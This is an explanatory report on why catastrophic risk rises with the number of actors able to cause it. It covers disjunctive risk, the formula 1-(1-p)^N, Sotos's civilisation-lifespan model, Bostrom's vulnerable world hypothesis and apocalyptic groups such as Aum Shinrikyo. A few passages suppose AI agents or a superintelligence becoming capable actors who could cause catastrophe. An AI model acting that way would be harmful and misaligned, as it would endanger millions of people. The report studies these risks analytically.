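# Why catastrophic risk grows with the number of actors able to cause it

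## The claim, and the actors it concerns

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill millions of people, or do damage on a similar scale, across much of the world. Some of these dangers are natural, such as large asteroids and volcanic eruptions, and others come from war, engineered disease or accidents with powerful technology. The size of a man-made risk depends on how destructive the means are, how ready their holders are to use them, and how many separate holders there are. For most of history only states and armies could kill millions, and they needed years and the labour of many thousands of people to do it. Nuclear weapons made it possible for a few leaders to do the same harm with a single decision. Since about 2000, some scientists and philosophers have argued that biotechnology and other cheap techniques could give that ability to thousands of people, or more.

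The argument is that if any one of N actors can cause a catastrophe alone, safety requires every one of them to refrain, every year. Even if each actor is very unlikely to fail to refrain, the chance that at least one does grows with N, because each new actor adds a chance of harm and, other things being equal, doesn't reduce the chances already there.

Risk analysts call this structure disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a disjunctive model as one in which any one of several conditions is enough to cause the disaster. The disaster is therefore at least as probable as the most likely condition. In a conjunctive model, all the conditions must hold, so the disaster is no more probable than the least likely one. Capable actors combine disjunctively, since any one of them could cause the catastrophe.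 The steps a single actor must take usually combine conjunctively, since that actor has to obtain the means and then carry out every step. Much of the disagreement about these risks arises because some people focus on how many actors there could be, and others on how much each actor would have to get right.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one well-funded group, and a majoritarian strategy needs most voters, legislators or countries. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, and he judged such strategies unworkable because a single defector can defeat them. Ordinary law is majoritarian. It never stops all crime, but it works well enough because a single criminal can do only so much damage. Once a single defector can do global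 damage, a law that most people obey no longer suffices. Preventing disaster for a while doesn't help much either, because a risk that persists will eventually lead to one. Yudkowsky made the comparison with people who never aged, who would still die in accidents sooner or later.

### What the terms mean

A *capable actor* is a person, group, state or AI system that could cause the catastrophe without anyone else's consent. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) counts only those who have the "full stack", meaning they can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it on the scale required. He notes that designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but knowing a design does not by itself make someone a capable actor. The number of capable actors can fall as well as rise, because a remedy that people already have removes from the count everyone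 whose only means of harm it defeats.

An actor must be able to cause the catastrophe without anyone else's consent. Ten conspirators who each hold one indispensable part of a weapon therefore count as one actor, since any of them can stop it, while ten people who each hold a complete weapon count as ten. Heads of state are harder to classify, because a launch order passes through officers who might refuse it. Sotos still treats each leader as a single actor, which is reasonable as long as the chain of command works as designed.

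*N* is the number of capable actors at a given time. The *per-actor probability*, *p*, is the chance that one capable actor causes the catastrophe in a year, for any reason. Failed attempts don't count, so an actor who tries every year but almost always fails may have a small *p*.

The *total rate*, *Np*, is the sum of all the per-actor probabilities. Because real actors differ, *p* is their average probability. The total rate is also the expected number of catastrophes a year, so a total rate of 0.01 means one a century on average. This holds even if actors imitate or deter one another, provided that each actor's probability already reflects that influence. Calculating the chance of at least one catastrophe from the total rate requires a further assumption, normally *independence*, which means that what one actor does gives no information about what another will do.

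In this report, a *catastrophe* is an event that kills at least ten million people. The figure comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic, who count 10 million deaths or a loss of 10 trillion dollars as a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths or a loss of 10 billion. They deliberately leave the range in between vague, which is fine for an introduction to a whole field, but a calculation needs a single threshold. This report uses deaths because they are easier than dollars to compare across wars, epidemics and attacks. Such catastrophes are rare, but Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list of past cases includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the influenza of 1918, both world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. An army or a government was behind each of the man-made cases.

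N depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Sotos counts only actors who could end technical civilisation, and he puts today's number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If the threshold is ten million deaths, the count probably includes most of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. Catastrophes of that size could also recur, unlike the end of civilisation.

A lower threshold causes the opposite problem. In 2017 Martin Rees, the British cosmologist and Astronomer Royal, bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" beginning by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties within six months. UnHerd, which reproduced the terms, reported after the deadline that the bet was still unsettled, and Rees (2021) returned to it that June in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*. Casualties ordinarily include the sick and injured as well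 as the dead, so an event could win Rees the bet while falling far short of ten million deaths. The probability someone assigns to a million casualties is therefore a poor guide to the probability of ten million deaths.

### Two worlds

Suppose that ten heads of state each command a large nuclear arsenal, and that each has one chance in ten thousand of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total rate is 10 × 1/10,000, or one in a thousand a year. Now suppose instead that the arsenals are gone, but ten thousand people hold some cheap means of mass harm, and each has one chance in a million of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each person is a hundred times safer than a head of state was, but the total rate is 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a hundred, which is ten times as high. To bring the rate back down to one in a thousand, each person would have to be a thousand times safer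 than a head of state was.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured p for either group. The example shows how much better the actors in a large group must behave to keep the total risk no higher than a small group's.

The two worlds also differ in how the danger can be managed. Ten heads of state are easy to identify, so their rivals can watch them, bargain with them and threaten them. Yudkowsky observes in Bostrom and Cirkovic that nuclear states have no shield against one another and depend on a balance of terror. Such threats work on opponents who can be identified and want to survive. Among ten thousand people, some will be unknown to any government and a few may not care whether they live. A government could respond by watching everyone who might belong to the group. In an interview with The Sunday Times, Rees expected the growing power of individuals and small groups to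 create this kind of "tension between security and liberty".

### Malice, recklessness and mistaken judgement

p covers every way an actor might cause the harm, not only the terrorism that public discussion tends to focus on. Sotos's list of reasons why an actor might set off the disaster includes hate, greed, lust for power, gullibility, ineptitude, mental illness and equipment without a fail-safe. Most of these fit one of three types of actor. *Malicious* actors want the harm. *Reckless* actors know, or could easily find out, that an act is dangerous, but go ahead for money, prestige or advantage. *Mistaken* actors mean well but wrongly think a dangerous act is safe or overrate the good it will do.

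One way to distinguish mistaken, reckless and malicious actors is to ask what each would do if they knew the true odds of disaster. The mistaken actor would stop, the reckless one would carry on, and the malicious one would be encouraged. Mental illness can make a person mistaken, reckless or malicious.

Each has left some trace in the record. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sent members to Africa in the 1990s to look for the Ebola virus. The Spectator (2003), reviewing a book in which Rees tells the story, notes that they failed to find it. A group like this, with malice but not the capability, does not count towards N. Rees, in his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic, describes the Cold War superpowers as liable to stumble into nuclear war "through muddle and miscalculation", though neither side wanted it. Sotos attributes a worldwide epidemic, which he caught in early 1978, to an organism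 preserved in a laboratory. Few scholars put that outbreak down to malice. It also killed far fewer than ten million people, so it is evidence that the route exists, but not of how often it would lead to a catastrophe in the sense used here.

The risks from malice, recklessness and mistaken judgement add together. Suppose that each of the ten thousand people in the second world has, in a given year, one chance in ten million of causing the catastrophe through malice, three through recklessness and six through mistaken judgement. Together these make the one in a million assumed above. A perfect screening programme that caught every malicious person would lower the total rate only from 10 in a thousand to 9 in a thousand. If malice made up nearly all of the risk, the same programme might remove nearly all of it. Evidence is needed to tell which split is nearer the truth, and the answer affects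 which precautions are worth taking. Mistaken actors are also subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful act gets done too often because any one of many well-meaning agents can do it alone.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement of the claim that danger grows as more actors gain the power to destroy is *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000 by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) contrasted genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy argued that the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so accidents and abuses would come within the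 reach of individuals and small groups. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also warned that an organism or a self-copying machine can multiply, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

Joy had in mind Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's in a 17-year bombing campaign. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist, which separates willingness from capability. Joy was less careful in claiming that knowledge alone would be enough. Aum Shinrikyo had money and followers as well as the will, and its search for Ebola still failed.

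Rees made the case in 2003 in *Our Final Century*, published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. He gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100, an estimate that covers much besides lone actors, and blamed "malign intent, or just ... misadventure" (quoted in a South China Morning Post review). He argued that the new threats might come less from governments, or even rogue states, than from individuals and small groups. Turney's (2003) review in *The Independent* ran under a line about a bored teenager destroying the planet. Five years later, in his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic, Rees wrote that millions of people would have access to biological and computer expertise, and asked whether the global village could cope with its village idiots when even one might be too many. He expected the world to face this problem within ten to twenty years, or by 2028 at the latest.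 No individual is known to have caused a catastrophe of ten million deaths so far.

The same volume contains the shortest version of the idea, Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He called it "Moore's Law of Mad Science", after the rule of thumb that computer chips double in power every couple of years. Nobody has measured any such minimum, but the number of people above it would grow quickly as it fell. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, with far more people near the middle than at the extremes, so a threshold that fell from 145 to 133 over 18 years would let in about ten times as many people.

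Later, writers trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations built formal models. In 2013, Cooper gave every member of a population of ten billion the same tiny yearly chance of releasing an epidemic. Sotos generalised this in 2018 to any number of actors and any technology. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", from 2019, is the related philosophical claim that some technologies would make devastation almost certain under present institutions.

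AI research agents (programs that do multi-step research tasks with little supervision) and laboratories in which robots run the experiments have since made the question topical. In Joy's account, knowledge was the only thing an individual would still need, and these systems can supply some of it and some of the skilled labour. They could also become capable actors themselves, a possibility Sotos had already allowed for by letting his count include machine intelligences.

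## How many small chances add up

The claim that risk grows with the number of capable actors rests on a short calculation. The easiest place to start is the chance that no catastrophe happens.

Suppose one actor has a chance p of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that this actor doesn't cause one is 1 − p. Now add a second actor with the same p. If the two are independent, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is (1 − p) × (1 − p). Each further actor multiplies the result by 1 − p once more, so the chance that none of N actors causes a catastrophe this year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is whatever remains:

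1 − (1 − p)^N

If two actors each have an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does is 2p − p². We subtract p² because adding the two probabilities double-counts the case in which both actors cause a catastrophe. If p is one in a million, p² is one in a trillion and hardly matters. With a million actors, there are so many of these overlaps that they do matter, and the total probability no longer rises in proportion to the number of actors.

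Raising a number very close to 1 to a very large power is awkward, so most people use an approximation. Any power can be rewritten with natural logarithms, and (1 − p)^N equals e^(N ln(1 − p)), where e is about 2.718. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, puts the error at about 5% when p is 0.1, and it shrinks quickly below that. The chance that nothing happens is therefore about e^(−Np), and the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is about

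1 − e^(−Np)

For a million actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the exact formula and the approximation agree to six decimal places. In the approximation, the risk depends on N and p only through their product, the total rate. This also holds when the actors' chances differ, with p as the average.

In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US Geological Survey uses the same formula to explain flood risk to homeowners, with years in place of actors. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Actors and years can also be combined. N actors over y years make Ny actor-years, each with the same chance p, so a thousand actors over a thousand years carry the same risk as a million actors over one year.

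The median waiting time is how long it takes for the chance of a first catastrophe to reach one half. Setting e^(−Npy) equal to one half and solving for y gives ln 2 ÷ Np, or about 0.693 ÷ Np.

### Where the risk is proportional to N

When Np is well below 1, e^(−Np) is close to 1 − Np, so the chance of a catastrophe in a year is about Np. Doubling the number of actors then roughly doubles the risk. Throughout the table, p is one in a million per year.

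| Capable actors (N) | Total rate (Np) | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in 30 years | Median wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 3% | 693 years |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 26% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 95% | 6.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | almost 100% | 0.7 years |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 25 days |

If each actor independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk grows almost in proportion to the number of actors up to about 100,000. The next tenfold increase in actors multiplies the risk by less than seven, and the one after that by only 1.6, because a probability can't exceed 1. Multiplying the number of actors by each one's yearly chance overstates the combined risk by about 5% when the product is 0.1 and by about 10% when it is 0.2.

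*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the chance of an engineered pandemic as "proportional to the number of people" with the skills and access to make one. This is right only while the total rate of catastrophes is small. The error at higher rates is harmless in practice, because a society with a total rate of 0.1 per year has only a 5% chance of getting through 30 years without a catastrophe. Any society that expects to avoid one for long must have a total rate small enough for the proportional rule to hold.

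Over longer periods, the proportional rule breaks down at smaller values of N. Raising N from 10,000 to 20,000 doubles the chance of a catastrophe in a single year, from 1% to 2%, but raises the chance over a century only from 63% to 86%. The median wait still halves each time N doubles, however high the risk already is, so it is more informative when the total rate is large.

### One catastrophe or several

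The expected number of catastrophes keeps rising as the number of actors grows. If a million independent actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the expected number is one a year. About 37% of years would have no catastrophe, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. The years with several catastrophes offset the years with none, so the average is still one.

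USGS notes that a thousand years of records should hold about ten floods of the size that has a 1% chance each year, but not at regular intervals. Some might be 15 years apart or less, and others 150 years or more. Likewise, if the total rate of catastrophes were 0.01 a year, more than a third of centuries would have none. A century without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the rate is below 0.01.

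A policy can look more or less worthwhile depending on whether a government is trying to reduce the expected number of catastrophes or the chance of at least one. Suppose it cuts the number of capable actors from ten million to five million. The expected number of catastrophes falls from ten a year to five, which saves fifty million lives a year if each catastrophe kills ten million people. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

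The same difficulty affects an argument in the 2021 essay. Sotos asks how much danger a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field, would add to a world where many people can already end civilisation. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation has a median lifespan of 231 years. Adding one more actor with the same chance, whether human or machine, shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the effect of the added actor might be trivial.

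His arithmetic is correct, but the newcomer adds the same one in a million to the total rate in both cases. It shortens the expected time to catastrophe by less in the more crowded world only because that time is already shorter there. The result also depends on the newcomer being about as dangerous as everyone else. An actor with 50,000 times the usual P would add as much to the rate as 50,000 typical actors.

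### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, first used the formula to ask how long a technical civilisation survives once many of its members can destroy it. He posted the paper in 2017, and the *International Journal of Astrobiology* published it online in January 2019. The paper starts from the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy might be sending signals. One term, L, is the average time a civilisation keeps sending them.

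The Sotos model has two parameters. E is the number of entities (people, groups or machines) able to end the civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. They correspond to N and p, except that the event is the end of technical civilisation and not ten million deaths. E depends mainly on the state of technology, and P on psychology and society. The probability that the civilisation is still there after y years is

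(1 − P)^(Ey)

and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ EP.

The number of surviving civilisations halves with each median survival time that passes, so a quarter last for two medians and about one in a thousand for ten. After 80 medians, only about one in 10^24 would remain, a far greater loss than is needed to explain why we have detected no others. If the median were a century, this would take 8,000 years, a short time by astronomical standards. The argument depends on EP staying well above zero in almost every civilisation, which nobody can check.

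To estimate E for Earth, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 179,765. He used these people, who have a working knowledge of the field, as a rough stand-in for people who could use biotechnology to cause a catastrophe. With E fixed at that number, the outcome depends only on P.

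| Yearly probability per person (P) | Median survival | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 5 months | almost nil |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.9 years | almost nil |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 17% |
| 1 in 100 million | 386 years | 84% |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3,900 years | 98% |

For an even chance of lasting a century, P would have to be about one in 26 million. For a 99% chance, it would have to be about one in 1.8 billion, and no survey or psychological test could confirm that the average member of the group was that safe. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low, even for the people who know how to do it.

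The years since 2015 are a partial check on these figures. If 179,765 people had each had a one in a million chance of ending civilisation every year since the count closed, the chance of it surviving until now would have been only about 14%. Its survival casts some doubt on this combination of E and P, but can't show which is too high. At one in ten million, the chance of surviving would have been 82%, so survival to date provides very little evidence about P at that level or below.

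### Who the PubMed count includes

Writing five papers on genetic techniques doesn't make someone a capable actor. The author might lack the money, the equipment or some practical skill that papers don't teach, and so not have Sotos's "full stack". The search term is also very broad. PubMed's indexers label papers with terms from a fixed vocabulary, and Loterre's online entry for the label *Genetic Techniques* lists genetic testing, pedigree, DNA fingerprinting and sequence alignment among its narrower topics. A PubMed search normally includes narrower topics, though the user can turn this off. If Sotos's search included them, he counted doctors who trace inherited illness through families and forensic scientists who identify suspects.

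The count can also miss staff in military and commercial laboratories, who may publish little or nothing, and skilled technicians, who often don't appear as authors. It leaves out anyone who entered the field after 2015 or whose papers all appeared before 2008.

Author names add a smaller error that can go either way. One author can appear under several versions of a name, and several authors can share one (Liu, Islamaj Doğan and colleagues, 2013, *Author Name Disambiguation for PubMed*). Two people called J. Miller with three papers each could pass Sotos's five-paper test as a single person, and one person with eight papers split between two spellings could fail it. The software Liu and colleagues built to tell authors apart still made mistakes on about one in ten of the pairs of papers they checked.

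The true number could be higher or lower than 179,765, but that figure is probably too high as a count of people who could act today, because it leaves out money and practical skill. In case knowledge alone isn't enough, Sotos's 2021 essay also counts people by wealth. On a list of the world's billionaires, about two dozen people and families had at least $50 billion, 228 had at least $10 billion and 2,755 had at least $1 billion. With P at one in a million, 2,755 actors give a median of 251 years, and two dozen give nearly 29,000 years. Nobody knows how much money it would take, and Sotos calls this part of his essay speculative.

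A rich person without the knowledge would have to hire people who have it. If those people understood the purpose, any of them could refuse, so the whole group would count as one actor. If an actor needs both the money and the knowledge, E can't be larger than the number of people with the money or the number with the knowledge, whichever is smaller, unless one person can trick others into helping.

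### When the number keeps growing

So far N has stayed fixed, but the main worry is that it will rise. Suppose that E grows at a steady rate r, so that after t years it has risen from E₀ to E₀e^(rt). The total rates of all the years up to t then add up to E₀P(e^(rt) − 1) ÷ r, whereas with constant E they would add up to E₀Pt. To find how long the growing population takes to reach the same accumulated risk as a constant one reaches in y years, set the first expression equal to E₀Py and solve for t. The result is the formula that Sotos gives:

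(1/r) ln(1 + ry)

If the median is 600 years when the number of capable actors, E, stays constant, then 1% annual growth in E shortens it to just under 200 years (Sotos gives about 190). By then E has grown only about sevenfold. The table applies the formula to two starting points, with p again at one in a million.

| Growth in N | Median wait, starting from 1,000 actors | Median wait, starting from 100,000 actors |
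|---|---|---|
| None | 693 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% a year | 207 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% a year | 71 years | 6.0 years |
| 10% a year | 43 years | 5.3 years |
| Doubling every three years | 22 years | 4.1 years |

Growth in the number of capable actors matters most when the starting risk is low. A world with a thousand such actors looks safe for centuries if their number stays constant, but if it doubles every three years, the probability of a catastrophe passes one half within a generation. When the risk is already high, growth makes little difference, because a catastrophe is likely to happen before the number rises much.

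Steady growth in N also reduces the benefit of making each actor safer. If N is constant, cutting p to a tenth makes the median wait ten times longer. If N is growing and the starting risk is low, the same cut adds only about 2.3 ÷ r years, where r is the growth rate. That is 230 years at 1% growth, 23 years at 10%, and ten years if N doubles every three years. Errors in estimating p therefore matter less when growth is rapid. If N doubled every three years from a low starting risk, two people whose estimates of p differed a hundredfold would expect the catastrophe only about 20 years apart.

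Because only the product of N and p enters the formula, a falling p can offset a growing N. If the total rate stays at 0.001 a year, a catastrophe is almost certain eventually, as Yudkowsky pointed out for any risk that persists. If the rate instead falls by 1% a year, the rates for all future years sum to 0.1, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 9.5%.

### Which assumptions matter most

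Errors in E or P change the median by the same factor, so a P that is ten times too high makes the median ten times too short. Sotos has some counts to support E, though his two ways of counting differ by a factor of several thousand. He has only assumed values for P, which makes it the weakest number in the model. Giving every actor the same P matters much less, because the total rate depends only on the sum of the actors' individual values.

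Sotos also assumes that every attempt to end civilisation succeeds, which is probably the assumption that most exaggerates the danger. A real attempt is a risk chain, in which the actor must complete every step before any harm occurs. With five steps and even odds at each, about 3% of attempts would succeed, and the median of 3.9 years would become 123 years. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median would be 386 years. Anyone who takes P from data on how often people attempt mass murder has to multiply it by the chance of success before using it in the formula.

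A constant P also assumes that nobody learns from earlier attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024), which applies the formula to groups of AI systems, calls it a "naive model", partly because developers may notice failed attempts and react. Governments would also react to a failed attack, perhaps with tighter controls that lowered P for everyone. But a widely reported failure could also raise P by teaching the next attacker something. A constant P may be a fair approximation over a few years, but it is hard to believe over several centuries.

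Sotos's model stops at the first event, which makes sense if that event ends technical civilisation. Stopping there doesn't affect the median wait for a first event, but it leaves out later ones. Those matter for catastrophes on the scale of ten million deaths, because the world would go on with most of its capable actors still in place. At a total rate of 0.02 per year, the median wait for a first catastrophe is about 35 years, and a century would bring two on average.

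## Why a few dangerous actors make up most of the total

The chance of a catastrophe depends on the average p, but an average can hide where the risk comes from. People differ enormously in how ready they are to kill, and laboratories differ in how careful they are. To show this, write out the total rate as a sum, with a separate probability for each actor:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

Suppose a million actors can each cause a catastrophe. In a given year, 100 of them each have a one in a thousand chance of doing so, and the other 999,900 each have a one in a billion chance. The 100 dangerous actors together contribute 100 × 1/1,000, or 0.1, expected catastrophes per year, while the others together contribute about 0.001. So about 99% of the expected catastrophes come from the 100 dangerous actors, who are 0.01% of all the actors.

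The average p in this population is about one in ten million, but a dangerous actor's p is ten thousand times higher than that and an ordinary actor's is a hundred times lower. A researcher who interviewed a thousand of these people at random would have a 90% chance of meeting no dangerous ones, and might then estimate a total rate a hundred times too low.

### The break-even fraction

Dangerous actors can be very rare and still account for half of the total. Let f be their share of the population, p_D their yearly probability and p_O the yearly probability of an ordinary actor. Dangerous and ordinary actors contribute equally when

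f × p_D = (1 − f) × p_O

Solving for f gives p_O ÷ (p_D + p_O), which is almost exactly p_O ÷ p_D if dangerous actors are far riskier than ordinary ones. In the example, this ratio is one in a million, so a single dangerous actor among the million adds as much to the total rate as all the ordinary actors combined. Ten dangerous actors in the million would account for 91% of the total, and 100 would account for 99%.

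The table shows how the total rate changes when half of the ordinary actors, half of the dangerous ones, or half of both lose the ability to cause a catastrophe.

| Who loses the ability | Number of people | Total rate left | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.101 | 6.9 years |
| Half of the ordinary actors | 499,950 | 0.1005 | 6.9 years |
| Half of the dangerous actors | 50 | 0.051 | 13.6 years |
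| Half of both | 500,000 | 0.0505 | 13.7 years |

Stopping 50 dangerous people reduces the total rate about a hundred times as much as stopping half a million ordinary ones. Excluding half the population at random would also halve the total rate, but almost all of the reduction would come from the 50 or so dangerous people it happened to exclude, who are hard to identify in advance.

### Unequal actors are at least as dangerous as equal ones

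Two populations can have the same average p and still differ in the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is the product of all the terms 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂ and so on. By a standard theorem, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the Nth root of the product of N non-negative numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. The average of these terms is 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average p, so

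[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)]^(1/N) ≤ 1 − p̄

Raising both sides to the power N gives

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N) ≤ (1 − p̄)^N

The right-hand side is the chance of a year without a catastrophe when every actor has the average probability p. If the actors' probabilities differ but have the same average, that chance is lower.

In the extreme case, one of a million actors is certain to cause a catastrophe in a given year (p = 1) and the others have no chance of causing one (p = 0). The average probability is one in a million, and the expected number of catastrophes is one a year. If all million actors had that average probability instead, the expected number would be the same, but there would be a 37% chance of a year without a catastrophe.

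Inequality between actors barely changes the total risk unless somebody has a large p. In the example with 100 dangerous actors, the chance of a catastrophe in a year is 9.611%, compared with 9.607% for a million equal actors with the same average p. But inequality does determine which people are worth worrying about.

To add up unequal actors, Sotos chooses a baseline probability and counts an actor with k times that probability as k baseline actors. Three actors at six times the baseline would add 3 × (6 − 1), or 15, to N, because N already includes each of them once. In the example, each dangerous actor counts as a million ordinary ones, so the population is as risky as 101 million ordinary actors.

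Sotos limits the shortcut to actors whose p is no more than about 0.1, because it becomes less accurate above that. One of his examples slightly exceeds the limit. If one of his 2,755 billionaires has a 15% chance each year of ending civilisation, instead of one in a million, civilisation's median survival time falls from 251 years to 4.2. The shortcut would give 4.5 years. That one person accounts for about 98% of the total rate.

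His count of 179,765 people who have written genetics papers has the same weakness. If each has a p of one in ten million, the median wait is 39 years. If 18 of them, or one in ten thousand, have a p of one in a hundred and the rest stay at one in ten million, the median wait is 3.5 years. We can't distinguish these two situations by counting papers.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The dangerous few described so far are hypothetical. The best-known argument that they exist, and would act if they could, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 after reading that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of extracting energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,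 both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only cheap, common materials.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could have kept the secret. If Szilard had explained the danger to his colleagues, he would have spread the knowledge, and if he had said nothing, they would have made the discovery themselves. A ban on nuclear physics would have led students to guess the reason. Once the secret was out, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments confiscate the materials, watch everyone closely and execute people on the spot for possessing them.

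No single person in this scenario can destroy civilisation, since each bomb destroys one city. Bostrom claims that hundreds of people would each use at least one.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises the story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is more than a billion people, over a hundred times the threshold of ten million deaths. Bostrom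 leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for the actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and can't be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He has no survey to support the figure, but he reasons that human character and circumstances vary so much that some small fraction of people will choose any action, however immoral or self-defeating.

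People who want mass death add to the total rate only if they are also able to cause it. If one person in a million wants mass death, a random group of 180,000 people has an 84% chance of containing none, while a group of ten million would contain about ten. A small group of capable actors may therefore include no one who wants mass death, unless such people seek out the necessary training, in which case they would be overrepresented from the start.

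Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that depend mainly on how the typical actor behaves, rather than on the residual. A technology might make a nuclear first strike safe for whoever launched it, giving normal leaders a reason to launch one. Millions of people might each do slight damage for ordinary gain, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or a new technology might carry a danger that nobody had noticed. He points out that if only one actor in a million would choose to launch a first strike, it wouldn't be very alarming for a handful of actors to be able to.

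Halving the number of dangerous actors in the worked example halves the total rate, but Bostrom thinks that when mass destruction is easy, halving the residual might reduce the risk of devastation by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might take one or hundreds, and Bostrom treats each tenfold range of that number as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between half of the residual and all of it, and a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range. If the possibilities span six such ranges, the chance that halving helps is 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5%, and if they span three, it is 10%. The results differ because the worked example has a small total rate, so each dangerous actor adds to the risk, while Bostrom is describing a world with so many willing people that half of them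 would usually be enough.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody had shown him a data series showing small groups doing more and more harm with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers. His objection counts against the view that technology is already moving steadily towards "easy nukes", but less against the possibility of a sudden discovery, which might come without any earlier trend.

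### People and groups who sought mass death

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, complained that scholars had studied dangerous technologies and neglected the people who might use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) compares two worlds. In one, everyone is peaceable and has weapons that could destroy the world. In the other, everyone is a psychopath, and a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. The psychopaths' world is more dangerous, though it has far fewer weapons.

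Torres (2016) argued in *Agential Risks* that someone who sets out to cause human extinction must be willing to die and must also want everyone else to die. Al-Qaeda and North Korea don't meet both conditions because they want to change the world and go on living in it. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group that they hope will survive. The people who might meet both conditions include some apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists, and individuals with private grievances, such as school shooters. They also include strict negative utilitarians, who hold that only reducing suffering matters and might conclude that a world without people would be better.

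This test is too strict for a catastrophe of ten million deaths. Torres (2023) distinguishes four aims in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence, and causing extinction. Only extinction requires the killer to die as well. Governments with ordinary political aims have also caused more than ten million deaths, so limited aims are only partly reassuring.

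Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that failed to find the Ebola virus, is the usual example of a group with unlimited aims. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group had to bring on the apocalypse. After losing an election, the group sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. In March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

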